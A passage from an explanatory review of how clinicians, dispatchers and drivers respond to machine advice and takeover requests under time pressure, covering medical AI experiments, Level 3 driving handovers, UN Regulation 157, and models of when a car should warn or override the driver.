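*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the experiment and found an effect similar in kind and size. When the AI's estimate was ten points higher, the expert's final estimate was about 4.1 points higher without the countdown and 4.8 with it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. But experts who felt more confident when they could see the AI's estimate relied on it more. A doctor who feels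 sure after seeing the machine's answer may feel that way only because they saw it.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig et al., 2024) examined cases in which the same 28 experts and the AI had erred in the same direction. Experts gave the AI's estimate more weight when it was close to their own mistaken one. They have little reason to object in such cases, because the AI appears to confirm their judgment. The researchers expected the countdown to strengthen this pattern, but it slightly weakened it. They suggest that people in a hurry follow the advice whether or not it agrees with them.

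Earlier experiments cited by Rosbach and colleagues also conflict. Time pressure made people depend on automation more in one experiment and less in another.

### Emergency calls in Copenhagen

Someone who phones for help may not realise that the patient has had a cardiac arrest. The dispatcher has to work it out from the caller's answers, then send an ambulance and explain how to do chest compressions. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a machine learning model that analysed the conversation during calls to Copenhagen's emergency service and updated the probability of an arrest every second.

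When the probability passed a threshold, the researchers' software randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. In one group, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen, and in the other, the software recorded the alert but hid it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they heeded it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

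The main comparison covered 654 calls about confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers who saw alerts recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1 percent), and those who did not see them recognised 304 of 336 (90.5 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance (P = .15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups, and dispatchers gave instructions for chest compressions in 65 percent of calls with visible alerts and 62 percent of calls without them. On average, dispatchers recognised an arrest 20 seconds after an alert they could see and 22 seconds after one hidden from them, so seeing the alerts hardly sped them up.

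The trial could have missed a small benefit, because Blomberg and colleagues had planned it to detect a difference of ten percentage points. But a larger benefit had seemed possible. Across all 169,049 calls that the model analysed, it detected 85.0 percent of the 1,110 arrests, compared with 77.5 percent for the dispatchers. (The dispatchers did better than that in the trial because it included only arrests the model had detected, which were probably easier to recognise.)

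The model also raised more false alarms, flagging 2.6 percent of calls that were not arrests, compared with 0.4 percent for the dispatchers. Because arrests are so rare, only 17.8 percent of the model's alerts were correct, compared with 55.8 percent of the dispatchers' suspicions.

### Why ignoring one alert can look sensible

A dispatcher who ignores alerts that are wrong more than four times out of five may seem reasonable. The case for ignoring them is even stronger than the error rate alone would make it, because dispatchers already treated many of the flagged calls as cardiac arrests. Obeying the model would have changed only the calls they judged differently.

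Across both groups, dispatchers missed 54 arrests that the model had detected, 22 with a visible alert and 32 with a hidden one. The model also produced 4,283 false alerts. Dispatchers had sent a full cardiac arrest response to nearly two-thirds of these calls anyway, but not to the other 1,519. So when the model signalled an arrest and the dispatcher did not act on one, the model was right in 54 of 1,573 cases, or 3.4 percent.

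The dispatchers' disagreement was good evidence. When they disagreed with an alert, the probability that the call involved a cardiac arrest fell from 17.8 to 3.4 percent. A dispatcher could dismiss twenty such alerts and still have about an even chance of never having missed an arrest, so her own experience would give her good reason to conclude that the alerts were a nuisance.

If the dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more urgent responses to people who were not in cardiac arrest. The number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens would have risen by 2.7 percent, from 56,449 to 57,968. Over the sixteen months of the trial, that is about three extra dispatches a day and one extra arrest recognised every nine days.

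Both descriptions are accurate, and the odds rule reconciles them. There were about 28 unnecessary dispatches for each additional cardiac arrest identified, so obeying the alert is better if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as harmful as sending an unnecessary urgent response. In that case, the dispatcher can do better by acting on this alert even when nearly certain that it is false.

Whether the harms differ by that much depends on facts the trial did not measure. Suppose that recognising an arrest during the call raises the patient's chance of survival by 5 percentage points. Then 54 more recognised arrests would save two or three lives, with about 560 extra dispatches for each life saved. That seems well worth it if the service has spare ambulances, but it may not be if the nearest crew has to leave another patient waiting. A dispatcher would have difficulty working out which is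 true in the middle of a call.

The figure of 54 also holds only if dispatchers who obeyed every alert would work as before on calls without one. The model missed about 170 arrests, some of which the dispatchers caught themselves. If they came to treat the lack of an alert as a sign that there was no arrest, they could miss more of these, and missing 54 more would cancel the gain.

Blomberg and colleagues say that further training might make dispatchers comply more with the machine's advice. The training would have to overcome uneven feedback, because dispatchers see when they have sent an ambulance unnecessarily but may never hear about a cardiac arrest they missed.

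### Recommendations that arrive too late

When an injured child reaches an emergency department, the team leader has a few minutes to decide on treatments such as a blood transfusion or brain surgery. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested AI support for these two decisions in an online experiment with 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers from six American health systems.

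Each participant worked through twelve cases based on real patients, chosen because one of the decisions was borderline. A recorded voice reported the ambulance crew's account and then the examination findings, which took about a minute and a half. Participants had until thirty seconds after the recording ended to answer, with a countdown clock on the screen. In three cases they had no AI support. In three more, a display collected the patient's details as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal ones. In the other six, the same display also gave recommendations on blood and on brain surgery when the recording ended. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

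The analysis covered 816 decisions after one participant with technical problems was excluded. The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with information and recommendations as with no AI support (95 percent confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high, but this difference was not statistically significant. Neither kind of support made people slower.

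The timing of the answers makes it doubtful that the recommendations explain this result. In 134 of the 408 decisions in the condition with recommendations, about a third, the participant had answered and moved on before any recommendation appeared. Final answers that participants chose while the recording was still playing were right 64 percent of the time in that condition, 55 percent with information alone and 56 percent with no AI. Until the recording ended, the displays with recommendations and with information alone worked the same way. Part of the gap between those two conditions arises because the 64 percent figure excludes people who changed a wrong answer after seeing the recommendation. But there were too few such changes to account for all of it, and the rest may be chance.

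Participants usually kept their answer when advice arrived after they had chosen it. In 66 cases, a correct recommendation appeared after a participant had chosen a wrong answer. Participants switched to the right answer in 15 of these cases and kept the wrong one in 51. Wrong recommendations had even less effect, and participants abandoned only 2 of the 31 right answers they had given before one appeared. This fits Cao and colleagues' experiments, in which people short of time kept the answer they already had.

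Participants gave about half of their first answers before the voice had reported the physical examination results, and they later changed only 11 percent of their decisions. An earlier recommendation might have influenced them more, but it would have been less accurate, because an AI system in a resuscitation receives most of its information when the team does, or later. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that AI tools for reading scans avoid this problem because they can finish their analysis before the doctor opens the image.

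### What clinicians said about disagreeing

Eighteen of the trauma providers said they had considered the recommendations, and twelve said they had ignored them. One emergency physician found a conflicting recommendation useful even if it was wrong, because it forced them to stop and think. A senior surgeon found it "discomfiting" and said it led to second-guessing. Others objected to the recommendations' lack of nuance, or to knowing nothing about how the system was trained.

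Some participants also worried that going against the AI could make their colleagues trust them less or expose them to legal trouble. A surgical resident said that in a real case "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says". The resident had no idea how accurate the AI was but would assume its developers had trained it to the best standard. Another resident thought going against the AI would be hard but possible, since doctors already have to disagree with test results at times.

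The counts don't support the first resident's fear, since participants hardly ever gave up a right answer for wrong advice. But most of them had settled on an answer before seeing the advice, and nobody was watching. A junior doctor who reads the recommendation first, in front of a senior colleague who has also read it, is in a weaker position. She would also have to explain her disagreement aloud while the team waits.

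### Rejecting dangerous doses

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, used a more realistic setting. They put 38 intensive-care physicians, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for six patients with sepsis. They then saw an AI recommendation, could revise their doses, and said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

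The researchers had invented all six recommendations, four of them safe and two dangerous. One dangerous recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor dose for a patient who had infected, leaky heart valves and already had high blood pressure.

The physicians stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The paper's headline figure of 92 percent for unsafe recommendations also includes physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion instead of stopping the AI.

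Those rates make a physician's objection only moderately strong evidence that the advice is unsafe. If 50 of a system's recommendations in 1,000 cases were unsafe, physicians would stop about 42 of them, along with 276 of the 950 safe ones, so only about 13 percent of the recommendations they stopped would be unsafe. That may be acceptable, since Festor and colleagues found that physicians with identical information chose very different doses, and stopping a safe dose does little harm if the doctor's own dose is also safe.

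Explanations seem to have contributed little. The AI screen offered four kinds, including the patient data that had most influenced the recommendation and the predicted effect of a change in dose on short-term mortality. The half of the physicians whose eye-tracking glasses worked looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look at the explanations more, or go back to the chart and the monitor to find out what was wrong. They may not have needed to, because they had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they could see that the AI's dose was extreme without knowing how the system chose it.

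Senior colleagues may help more. Physicians asked for a second opinion in 40 percent of cases before seeing the AI's advice and in 57 percent after seeing unsafe advice. Those with less than five years' experience in intensive care asked 70 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the others. No senior colleague actually came, so the increase from 83 to 92 percent assumes that one would have come in time and rejected the dose. The increase was also not statistically significant.

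In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse also made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. About 95 percent of the physicians kept to their decision, but the nurse persuaded two junior physicians to accept an unsafe recommendation they had stopped. Adam Hart faced similar pressure when a charge nurse told him to give fluids because of a sepsis alert, but that nurse had authority over him and the patient was real.

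Several features of the experiment probably made objecting easier than it would be on a ward. The researchers set no time limit and allowed about seven minutes per patient. The physicians always chose a dose before they saw the AI's. They also knew that nobody had yet tested the system on patients in real time, and the unsafe doses were far outside the normal range. A moderately wrong dose would have been a great mistake but not a clear one, in Raz's sense, and the physicians might well have missed it.

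The experiment also can't show how often a sepsis alert is right, because everyone knew from the start that the patients had sepsis. A hospital can learn that only by tracking an alert in use. Good results on past records are not enough. Festor and colleagues describe an alert for sudden kidney injury that had performed well on old data but made patients' outcomes worse once clinicians began to use it.

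### From the experiments to a real resuscitation

Only the experiments on laypeople and pathologists compared hurried decisions with unhurried ones. The trauma providers all worked under the same time limit, the intensive-care physicians had no limit, and the Copenhagen dispatchers all handled real emergency calls. These three studies show how clinicians treat machine advice in real or simulated urgent work, but not how much of their behaviour is due to the urgency.

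Under time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues' participants agreed with bad advice more often, while Cao and colleagues' participants relied on advice less. Whether participants made a first judgement before or after seeing the advice explains much of this difference. It may also explain why the pathologists fall in between. They had made their own estimates at least two weeks earlier, but they saw the AI's estimate beside each image when they looked at it again.

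The Copenhagen dispatchers may have gained so little from a model that outperformed them at finding cardiac arrests partly because its alerts came more than a minute into the call on average, when many dispatchers must already have formed a view. Their experience with the model probably mattered too, since they had months to notice that most alerts were false. People in a one-hour experiment have little chance to learn how often a machine is wrong, and researchers set the error rate to suit their design. The simulated trauma system, for example, was wrong a quarter of the time. Clinicians who met those errors every day would presumably come to trust it less, or learn which kinds of case it got wrong.

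A real resuscitation differs from an online case in other ways that could raise or lower reliance. A team leader who doubts a recommendation can ask for another blood pressure reading or feel the patient's abdomen, which the trauma providers could not do. She also has colleagues who may notice what she has missed. But people interrupt her, she is responsible for several decisions at once, and she may not look at the screen at all. Rosbach and colleagues note that even in pathology, real time pressure comes from the number of samples waiting rather than a countdown on each one.

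Advice from medical chatbots also takes time to read. *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which 92 physicians made better treatment plans with GPT-4, a long-superseded model, but spent more time on each case. In the paper's own study, twelve clinicians working through written cases tended to scan a chatbot's answer for one detail that confirmed what they thought, then move on. None of these cases was an emergency. A doctor with a minute to act would have even more reason to read that way, and would be more likely to miss information that should change her decision.

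These experiments therefore don't show that doctors in an emergency department will catch 83 percent of a real system's dangerous errors (Festor and colleagues) or abandon a correct judgement 7 percent of the time (Rosbach and colleagues). The tendency to keep the first answer is more likely than these figures to hold there, since it appeared among laypeople and trauma specialists on very different tasks. A hospital could check this fairly cheaply by recording when each piece of advice appeared on the screen and what the clinician had already ordered by then.

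## Handing control back to a human driver

A driver whose car hands back control may have been reading for half an hour, and she has a few seconds to take in the road and start driving. A doctor who rejects a machine's advice, by contrast, has usually examined the patient. The driver has to evaluate the traffic rather than the machine, but most experiments measure only how soon drivers move the controls.

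### Who has to watch the road

The standards body SAE defines six levels of driving automation, from Level 0 to Level 5. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) explains the three relevant here. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the driver may look away but must be ready to drive when the car issues a takeover request. A Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody takes over.

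Soares and colleagues see a paradox in Level 3, because the driver need not watch the road but must be able to take over at short notice. They add that Level 2 and Level 3 cars may differ less in technology than in who takes responsibility.

### From the request to stable control

Suppose a Level 3 car travelling at 120 km/h detects roadworks that close the lane 233 metres ahead. It sounds a takeover request. At that speed, it will reach the roadworks in seven seconds.

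The driver drops her book, looks up and takes hold of the wheel. Then she has to work out that her lane is closed, that the lane to her left is open, and that a van is coming up fast in it. She decides to brake and let the van pass. Her takeover time ends when she presses the pedal, but she may need several more seconds to change lanes and steady the car.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 papers on this sequence. It defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually take to be a steering wheel turn of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal press of more than 10 percent. Some researchers end the interval earlier, when the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues reject that measure partly because it hardly changes between situations, which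 suggests that people grab the wheel by reflex.

A hand on the wheel is therefore weak evidence that the driver has evaluated the situation. Pedal movement, the stricter measure, is only somewhat better, because a sensor can't detect why the pedal moved. A driver who brakes after 1.5 seconds may have understood the scene unusually fast, or the alarm may have startled her into braking in front of the van.

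### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. According to Liang and colleagues, the mean takeover times in the 520 cases from those studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Because these are averages, individual drivers' times must vary even more.

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer to respond if they were holding a device or doing a visual task. They responded sooner to a sound or a vibration than to a visual request alone. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues summarise, drivers watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual request and 1.88 seconds to respond to one that added a vibration.

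Dense traffic can delay a driver's takeover more than a phone conversation does. Körber and colleagues (2016) gave drivers seven seconds to take over at 120 km/h. Younger drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, but talking on the phone added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic density. Older drivers were about as fast as younger ones, and Zhang and colleagues also found no consistent effect of age. Not every analysis agrees about the effect of traffic, since a busy road may also keep drivers alert.

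Experience shortens takeovers too. Drivers in Zhang and colleagues' data responded faster if they had already taken over once in the same experiment, and Soares and colleagues note that almost all simulator studies begin with a practice drive. But a car owner might receive her first urgent request months after the salesperson explained the system.

Takeovers in real cars look faster, but the comparison is unfair because they were made by test drivers, who were supposed to be watching the road. A customer reading a book would presumably be slower. Four manufacturers recorded 1,143 takeovers while testing automated cars in California, and the manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the research literature.

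Most experiments also put a hazard in front of the car. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) describes an experiment without one, in which 26 drivers resumed control of a simulated car on a motorway when they felt ready. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and their times were longer and more variable if they had been reading. The slowest driver could surely have reacted sooner in an emergency, so 26 seconds is closer to the time she chose to take when she was free to settle first than to the time she needed. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest separating drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so.

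### Why a faster takeover can be a worse one

Drivers respond sooner when they have less time. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers responded after an average of 2.89 seconds when they had seven seconds and 2.10 seconds when they had five. The drivers with five seconds responded about 0.8 seconds sooner but started with two seconds less, so they had 2.9 seconds left to avoid the hazard after their first input, compared with 4.1 seconds for those with seven.

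A driver can speed up her movements much more easily than her understanding of the situation. If she is close to a barrier, she may brake as hard as she can without checking the mirror. Liang and colleagues report that short time budgets lead to overreactions and, in the worst case, collisions. A short takeover time can therefore mean that the driver acted before she knew enough.

Researchers have measured how quickly drivers take over far more often than how well they do it. All 36 simulator studies that Soares and colleagues reviewed reported takeover times, but only nine reported how close in time the car came to a collision, and eight reported how many drivers crashed.

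### Why the average driver is the wrong one to design for

Liang and colleagues found that takeover times are typically right-skewed. Most drivers respond within a few seconds, but some take much longer, and because takeover times can't fall below zero, no equally extreme fast responses balance the slow ones.

A worked example shows why this matters. Suppose the takeover time T of a group of drivers follows a log-normal distribution, in which ln T has a mean of ln 2.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Half the drivers respond within 2.4 seconds, and the mean is 2.72, which matches the average in the literature. The share of drivers who have done nothing after b seconds is

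1 − Φ(ln(b ÷ 2.4) ÷ 0.5),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Responding just before the deadline isn't enough, because the driver still has to avoid the hazard. In a 2021 experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, drivers needed at least four seconds after taking over to keep collisions below the researchers' chosen limit. The last column of the table is based on that figure.

| Time budget | Drivers who have done nothing by the deadline | Drivers with less than four seconds left when they respond, or who never respond in time |
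|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s (the mean) | 40% | 100% |
| 5 s | 7% | 96% |
| 7 s | 1.6% | 33% |
| 10 s | 0.2% | 3% |

With the skewed distribution, 16 drivers in 1,000 miss a seven-second deadline, whereas a designer who assumed a symmetrical bell curve with the same mean and spread would expect fewer than 2.

The share of very slow takeovers also grows quickly when conditions get worse. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread of takeover times increases with the mean. If a difficult task doubled every driver's takeover time in the example, the share who missed a ten-second deadline would rise from 0.2 percent to about 7 percent. The figures for long time budgets are already optimistic, because drivers tend to take longer when they have more time.

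### Can a budget be too long?

Researchers most often give drivers seven seconds to take over, though Gold and colleagues warned that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation after that long, and Eriksson and Stanton thought it might be too short for most drivers in real takeovers. Liang and colleagues list eleven experiments that recommend time budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds. In eight of them, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Those eight experiments show that more time helped, but they don't establish how much would have been enough.

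Liang and colleagues propose that takeover outcomes follow an inverted U as the time budget grows. With too little time, drivers react badly. More time makes takeovers safer and more comfortable, up to a peak. After that, extra time adds little safety because drivers have already done what they can, and outcomes gradually decline as takeovers become inefficient. A driver who receives a request long before she can see a reason for it may also dismiss it as a false alarm.

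The left side of the curve has much better support than the right. Liang and colleagues drew the curve from a qualitative reading of the literature, and they call for experiments to measure it. Their "outcome" combines safety with comfort and efficiency, so a decline doesn't necessarily mean more crashes. In one study, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

Their proposed remedy is an adaptive budget:

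time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.

The car would use what its cameras and sensors record about this driver and the traffic to predict how long she needs to take over, then add time for her to steady the car. Across the published experiments, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6 seconds, though the buffer partly reflects which time budgets the researchers happened to test.

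*Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) limits adaptive budgets to takeovers that the car can foresee, such as those for the end of a motorway or a stretch of bad weather. If an obstacle suddenly enters the lane, the physical situation determines how much time is available, and the car can't extend it for a slow driver. Liang leaves such cases to automatic manoeuvres.

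### When the car does not detect its own failure

A takeover request depends on the car detecting that it needs help. Soares and colleagues distinguish a system's known limits, which the manual lists and the car can often anticipate, from malfunctions that its designers did not foresee. A malfunctioning car may give no warning and carry on smoothly towards a stationary lorry.

In such a silent failure, the driver has to notice the problem and object by braking or steering. Her time budget has no clear start because nothing alerts her. Researchers usually count from the moment the danger becomes visible, but a driver who is looking elsewhere loses those seconds without knowing it. A Level 3 driver is allowed to look elsewhere, so she has little chance of catching a silent failure. At Level 2, the driver is responsible for catching it, as was the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed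 a pedestrian in 2018.

Drivers who are watching the road may still fail to take over when they need to. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 106 people drive on a test track in cars with a highly reliable automated system that they were supposed to supervise. After half an hour, the vehicle in front changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the system did not react. In the main comparison, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it. They crashed even though the researchers had told them about the system's limits and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The researchers concluded that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with it.

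More automation can make the problem worse. *Semi-automated versus highly automated driving in critical situations caused by automation failures* (Strand, Nilsson and colleagues, 2014) studied how drivers in a simulator responded when their cars failed to brake properly for the vehicle ahead. Drivers performed worse when the car had controlled both steering and speed than when it had controlled only speed.

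A supervising driver understandably waits for her car to brake. If it has braked correctly a thousand times, it will probably do so again, and a faulty car behaves exactly like a working one until the moment when it would normally brake. At 100 km/h, a system that brakes comfortably, at 4 metres per second squared, has to start about 3.5 seconds before the car would otherwise reach a stationary car ahead. A driver who brakes as hard as the car allows, at 8 metres per second squared, has to start about 1.7 seconds before. She therefore has less than two seconds to notice that the car isn't braking and to brake herself, which is shorter than the average takeover time after an alarm.

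Under the odds rule, she would do better to override early without waiting for proof, even if the car is very likely to brake on its own, because touching the brake four or five seconds ahead does little harm and hitting a stationary car can be fatal. But she would have to do this at almost every obstacle, and would then get little benefit from the automation. Most people presumably stop overriding early after a few weeks.

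### What the UN rules require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets safety rules for systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without supervision. It covers only roads where opposing traffic is separated and pedestrians and cyclists are banned. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, and the amended version allows up to 130 km/h.

The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand, and doesn't set one fixed time budget. It requires "sufficient time" for a safe transition and then specifies what the car must do:

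- **At the start.** The car issues the demand and switches off films or games on its own screens. It keeps driving, and may slow down.
- **Within 4 seconds.** If the driver has not responded, the car makes the warning more insistent.
- **After 10 seconds at the earliest.** If she still has not taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. It turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may begin at once.

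If the need for a handover is known in advance, for example at a motorway exit, the car must demand that the driver take over early enough for it to stop before the exit even if the driver does nothing. At 130 km/h, it covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking to a stop at the normal limit, so it would have to issue the demand more than half a kilometre before the exit. For an unforeseen event, such as a load falling from a lorry, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem, and brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent.

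In the simulator experiments, most of which allow seven seconds, a driver who does nothing hits the barrier. Under Regulation 157, a driver who does nothing for the ten seconds should end up in a stationary car, so the deadline in a foreseeable takeover is mostly imposed. The 2 drivers in 1,000 who miss it in the worked example would be stranded on a motorway, which is also dangerous, but they would not drive into the roadworks.

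The rules offer much less protection to a driver who responds quickly and badly. Once she takes the wheel, the car's duty to drive ends, even if she doesn't know there is a van beside her. A driver who wakes up and swerves may therefore be in more danger than one who sleeps through the warning.

The regulation is meant to keep the driver ready to take over. The car must detect whether she is in her seat with her belt fastened, and treat her as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, in the past 30 seconds. If she does not react to a warning, it must issue a transition demand within 15 seconds. To switch the system off by hand, she must also be in control of the steering. These checks can show that she is awake and holding the wheel, but not that she knows what is around her. The car can also switch off its own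 screen but not her phone, and handheld devices are among the things that make drivers slower to take over.

Silent failures are harder to regulate. Under United Nations rules, the car must recognise every situation in which it needs to hand over control, and check itself continuously for faults. A self-check can detect a failed sensor, but it is much less likely to detect that working software has mistaken a white lorry for open sky.

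In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations also cover systems that still need a person as a fallback. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company, the car must verify that this person is ready before it transfers control, and must bring itself to a safe state if nobody responds. An amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) shows that the text also refers to the driver's gaze at the area relevant to driving. Gaze is a better sign of awareness than a hand on the wheel, but not a sure one, since the drivers on the test track were also looking in the right place.

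One of the new texts, UN Regulation No. 185, allows countries to recognise each other's approvals. According to a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), it will take effect on the specified dates in member countries that have not objected or opted out. China has written its own mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, which takes effect on 1 July 2027 (TechNode, *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public*, 2026).

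### Carmakers retreat from Level 3

While regulators were finishing these rules, the best-known Level 3 cars were disappearing. In early 2026, only BMW and Mercedes offered the feature in Germany, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW charged 6,000 euros for a system that worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h, which in practice limited it to traffic jams. The Mercedes system worked at up to 95 km/h and, as Liang reports, gave drivers ten seconds to take over.

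BMW then left the Level 3 option out of the revised 7 Series, due in April 2026, and Mercedes left it out of the revised S-Class. S&P Global (2026) expected Mercedes to drop it from the revised EQS too, and reported that Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, had shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025. By late 2026, a German buyer who wanted a new car with Level 3 had almost no models to choose from.

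Other companies still plan to sell Level 3 systems. *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026) reports that General Motors will introduce a system in that model that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Volkswagen has begun Level 3 tests in Hefei, China, and aims to deliver cars in 2027.

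The safety argument for skipping Level 3 extends Bainbridge's argument to driving. A Level 3 car hands over control when driving is hardest and the driver is least prepared, and no fixed takeover time suits both quick and slow drivers. A Level 4 car avoids these problems because it never needs the driver to take over in a hurry. Autoblog's *BMW 7 Series Drops ‘Eyes-Off’ Driving as Mercedes Builds S-Class Robotaxi* (2026) describes Mercedes as taking this approach with an S-Class meant for robotaxi services.

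The manufacturers have a reasonable reply. BMW argued at launch, in *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*, that Level 3 improves both comfort and safety. The UN rules require the car to have a fallback if the driver fails to respond, and at traffic-jam speeds it can stop within a few dozen metres. BMW attributed its withdrawal to limited customer benefit and low demand, and neither it nor Mercedes said the reason was that handovers were dangerous. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that the company would return to Level 3 if it could make money from it.

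TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) describes BMW's handover problem as "managed rather than solved". That seems fair, since BMW mainly restricted where and how fast the car could drive itself. Those restrictions also made the option hard to sell. A Level 3 system that works at 130 km/h would be more useful, but a driver who took over badly would be travelling more than twice as fast as BMW's system allowed.

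For now, though, both companies have turned to more capable versions of Level 2, which are cheaper, and most customers are not getting Level 4. Ashby (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* that the new Mercedes system will let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h and will start some lane changes itself. It is due in Germany at the end of 2026. The driver must always be ready to take over and is not promised ten seconds' notice.

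If such a system replaces Level 3, the driver is no longer allowed to read, and she must catch failures the car doesn't warn her about, at twice the speed BMW allowed. Whether that is safer depends on how well people can supervise a car that rarely needs them to intervene. A camera can't detect whether she is relying on the car to brake, even if it confirms that she is looking at the road.

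## Whether a warning, a veto or the machine should have the last word

A takeover request gives the driver the last word, whether or not she is ready to use it. The car could instead brake for her, or stop her from steering into an occupied lane. Either would override the person in charge, and engineers have argued for decades about when a machine should be able to do that.

### The principle of final authority

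Much of the argument began in aviation. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, set out guidelines for NASA on designing automation around the pilot. The principle engineers most often take from Billings's work is that the human must have final authority over the automation. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, gives the reasoning, which is that the human bears the ultimate responsibility for safety and so must be in command. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic similarly requires drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances".

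In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) object that authority is of little use to someone who has no time to exercise it. A driver may understand a situation perfectly and still brake too late. A warning may not save her, because people sometimes ignore warnings and always need a moment to interpret them. Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that a machine may sometimes have to take control without being told to, even in a system designed around the human. They support this with a simple probability model of two driving situations.

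### Braking for the driver

In one situation, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver, who is distracted, doesn't. The computer has to judge whether the traffic is unsafe and whether the driver is already braking, and it can get either wrong. If it sounds a warning, the probability of preventing an accident is

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning).

U means that the traffic is unsafe, and NA means that the driver is taking no action. The same letters in quotation marks stand for the computer's judgement. P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer detects a real danger, and P("NA"|NA) is the probability that it detects that the driver isn't braking. P(IA|warning) is the probability that the driver initiates the right action when she hears the warning.

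If the computer brakes by itself, the result no longer depends on the driver responding to a warning. Suppose the computer detects 98 percent of dangers and 99 percent of failures to brake, and drivers respond in time to 70 percent of warnings. Automatic braking then prevents 97 percent of the accidents and a warning prevents 68 percent. Automatic braking can never prevent fewer accidents than a warning given at the same moment, because the warning adds a step that can fail.

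However, mistakes do more harm when the computer acts than when it only warns the driver. A false warning annoys her and makes her trust the system less, but sudden braking on a clear road may cause the car behind to hit her. The computer can reduce such errors by collecting evidence for longer before it decides. The delay reduces the benefit of a warning more than that of automatic braking, because a late warning leaves the driver less time to respond.

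### Blocking a lane change

In the other situation, the driver is about to move into the next lane and hasn't noticed a faster vehicle coming up behind. The computer infers her intention, for instance from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks the lane. If it detects a danger, it can warn her. It can instead apply soft protection, which stiffens the steering wheel but lets her push through with extra force, or hard protection, which briefly ignores her steering so that she can't override it.

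Inagaki and Sheridan give formulas but no numbers. The following values are invented:

- P("A"|A) = 0.95, the probability that the computer detects a lane change the driver is about to make
- P("U"|U) = 0.98, the probability that it detects a real danger in the next lane
- P(BO|warning) = 0.70, the probability that the driver breaks off the lane change when warned
- P(BO|soft protection) = 0.85, the probability that she breaks it off when the wheel stiffens
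- P("U"|S) = 0.02, the probability that it detects a danger when the lane is safe

| Response | Calculation | Unsafe attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hard protection | 0.95 × 0.98 | 93% |
| Soft protection | 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.85 | 79% |
| Warning | 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.70 | 65% |

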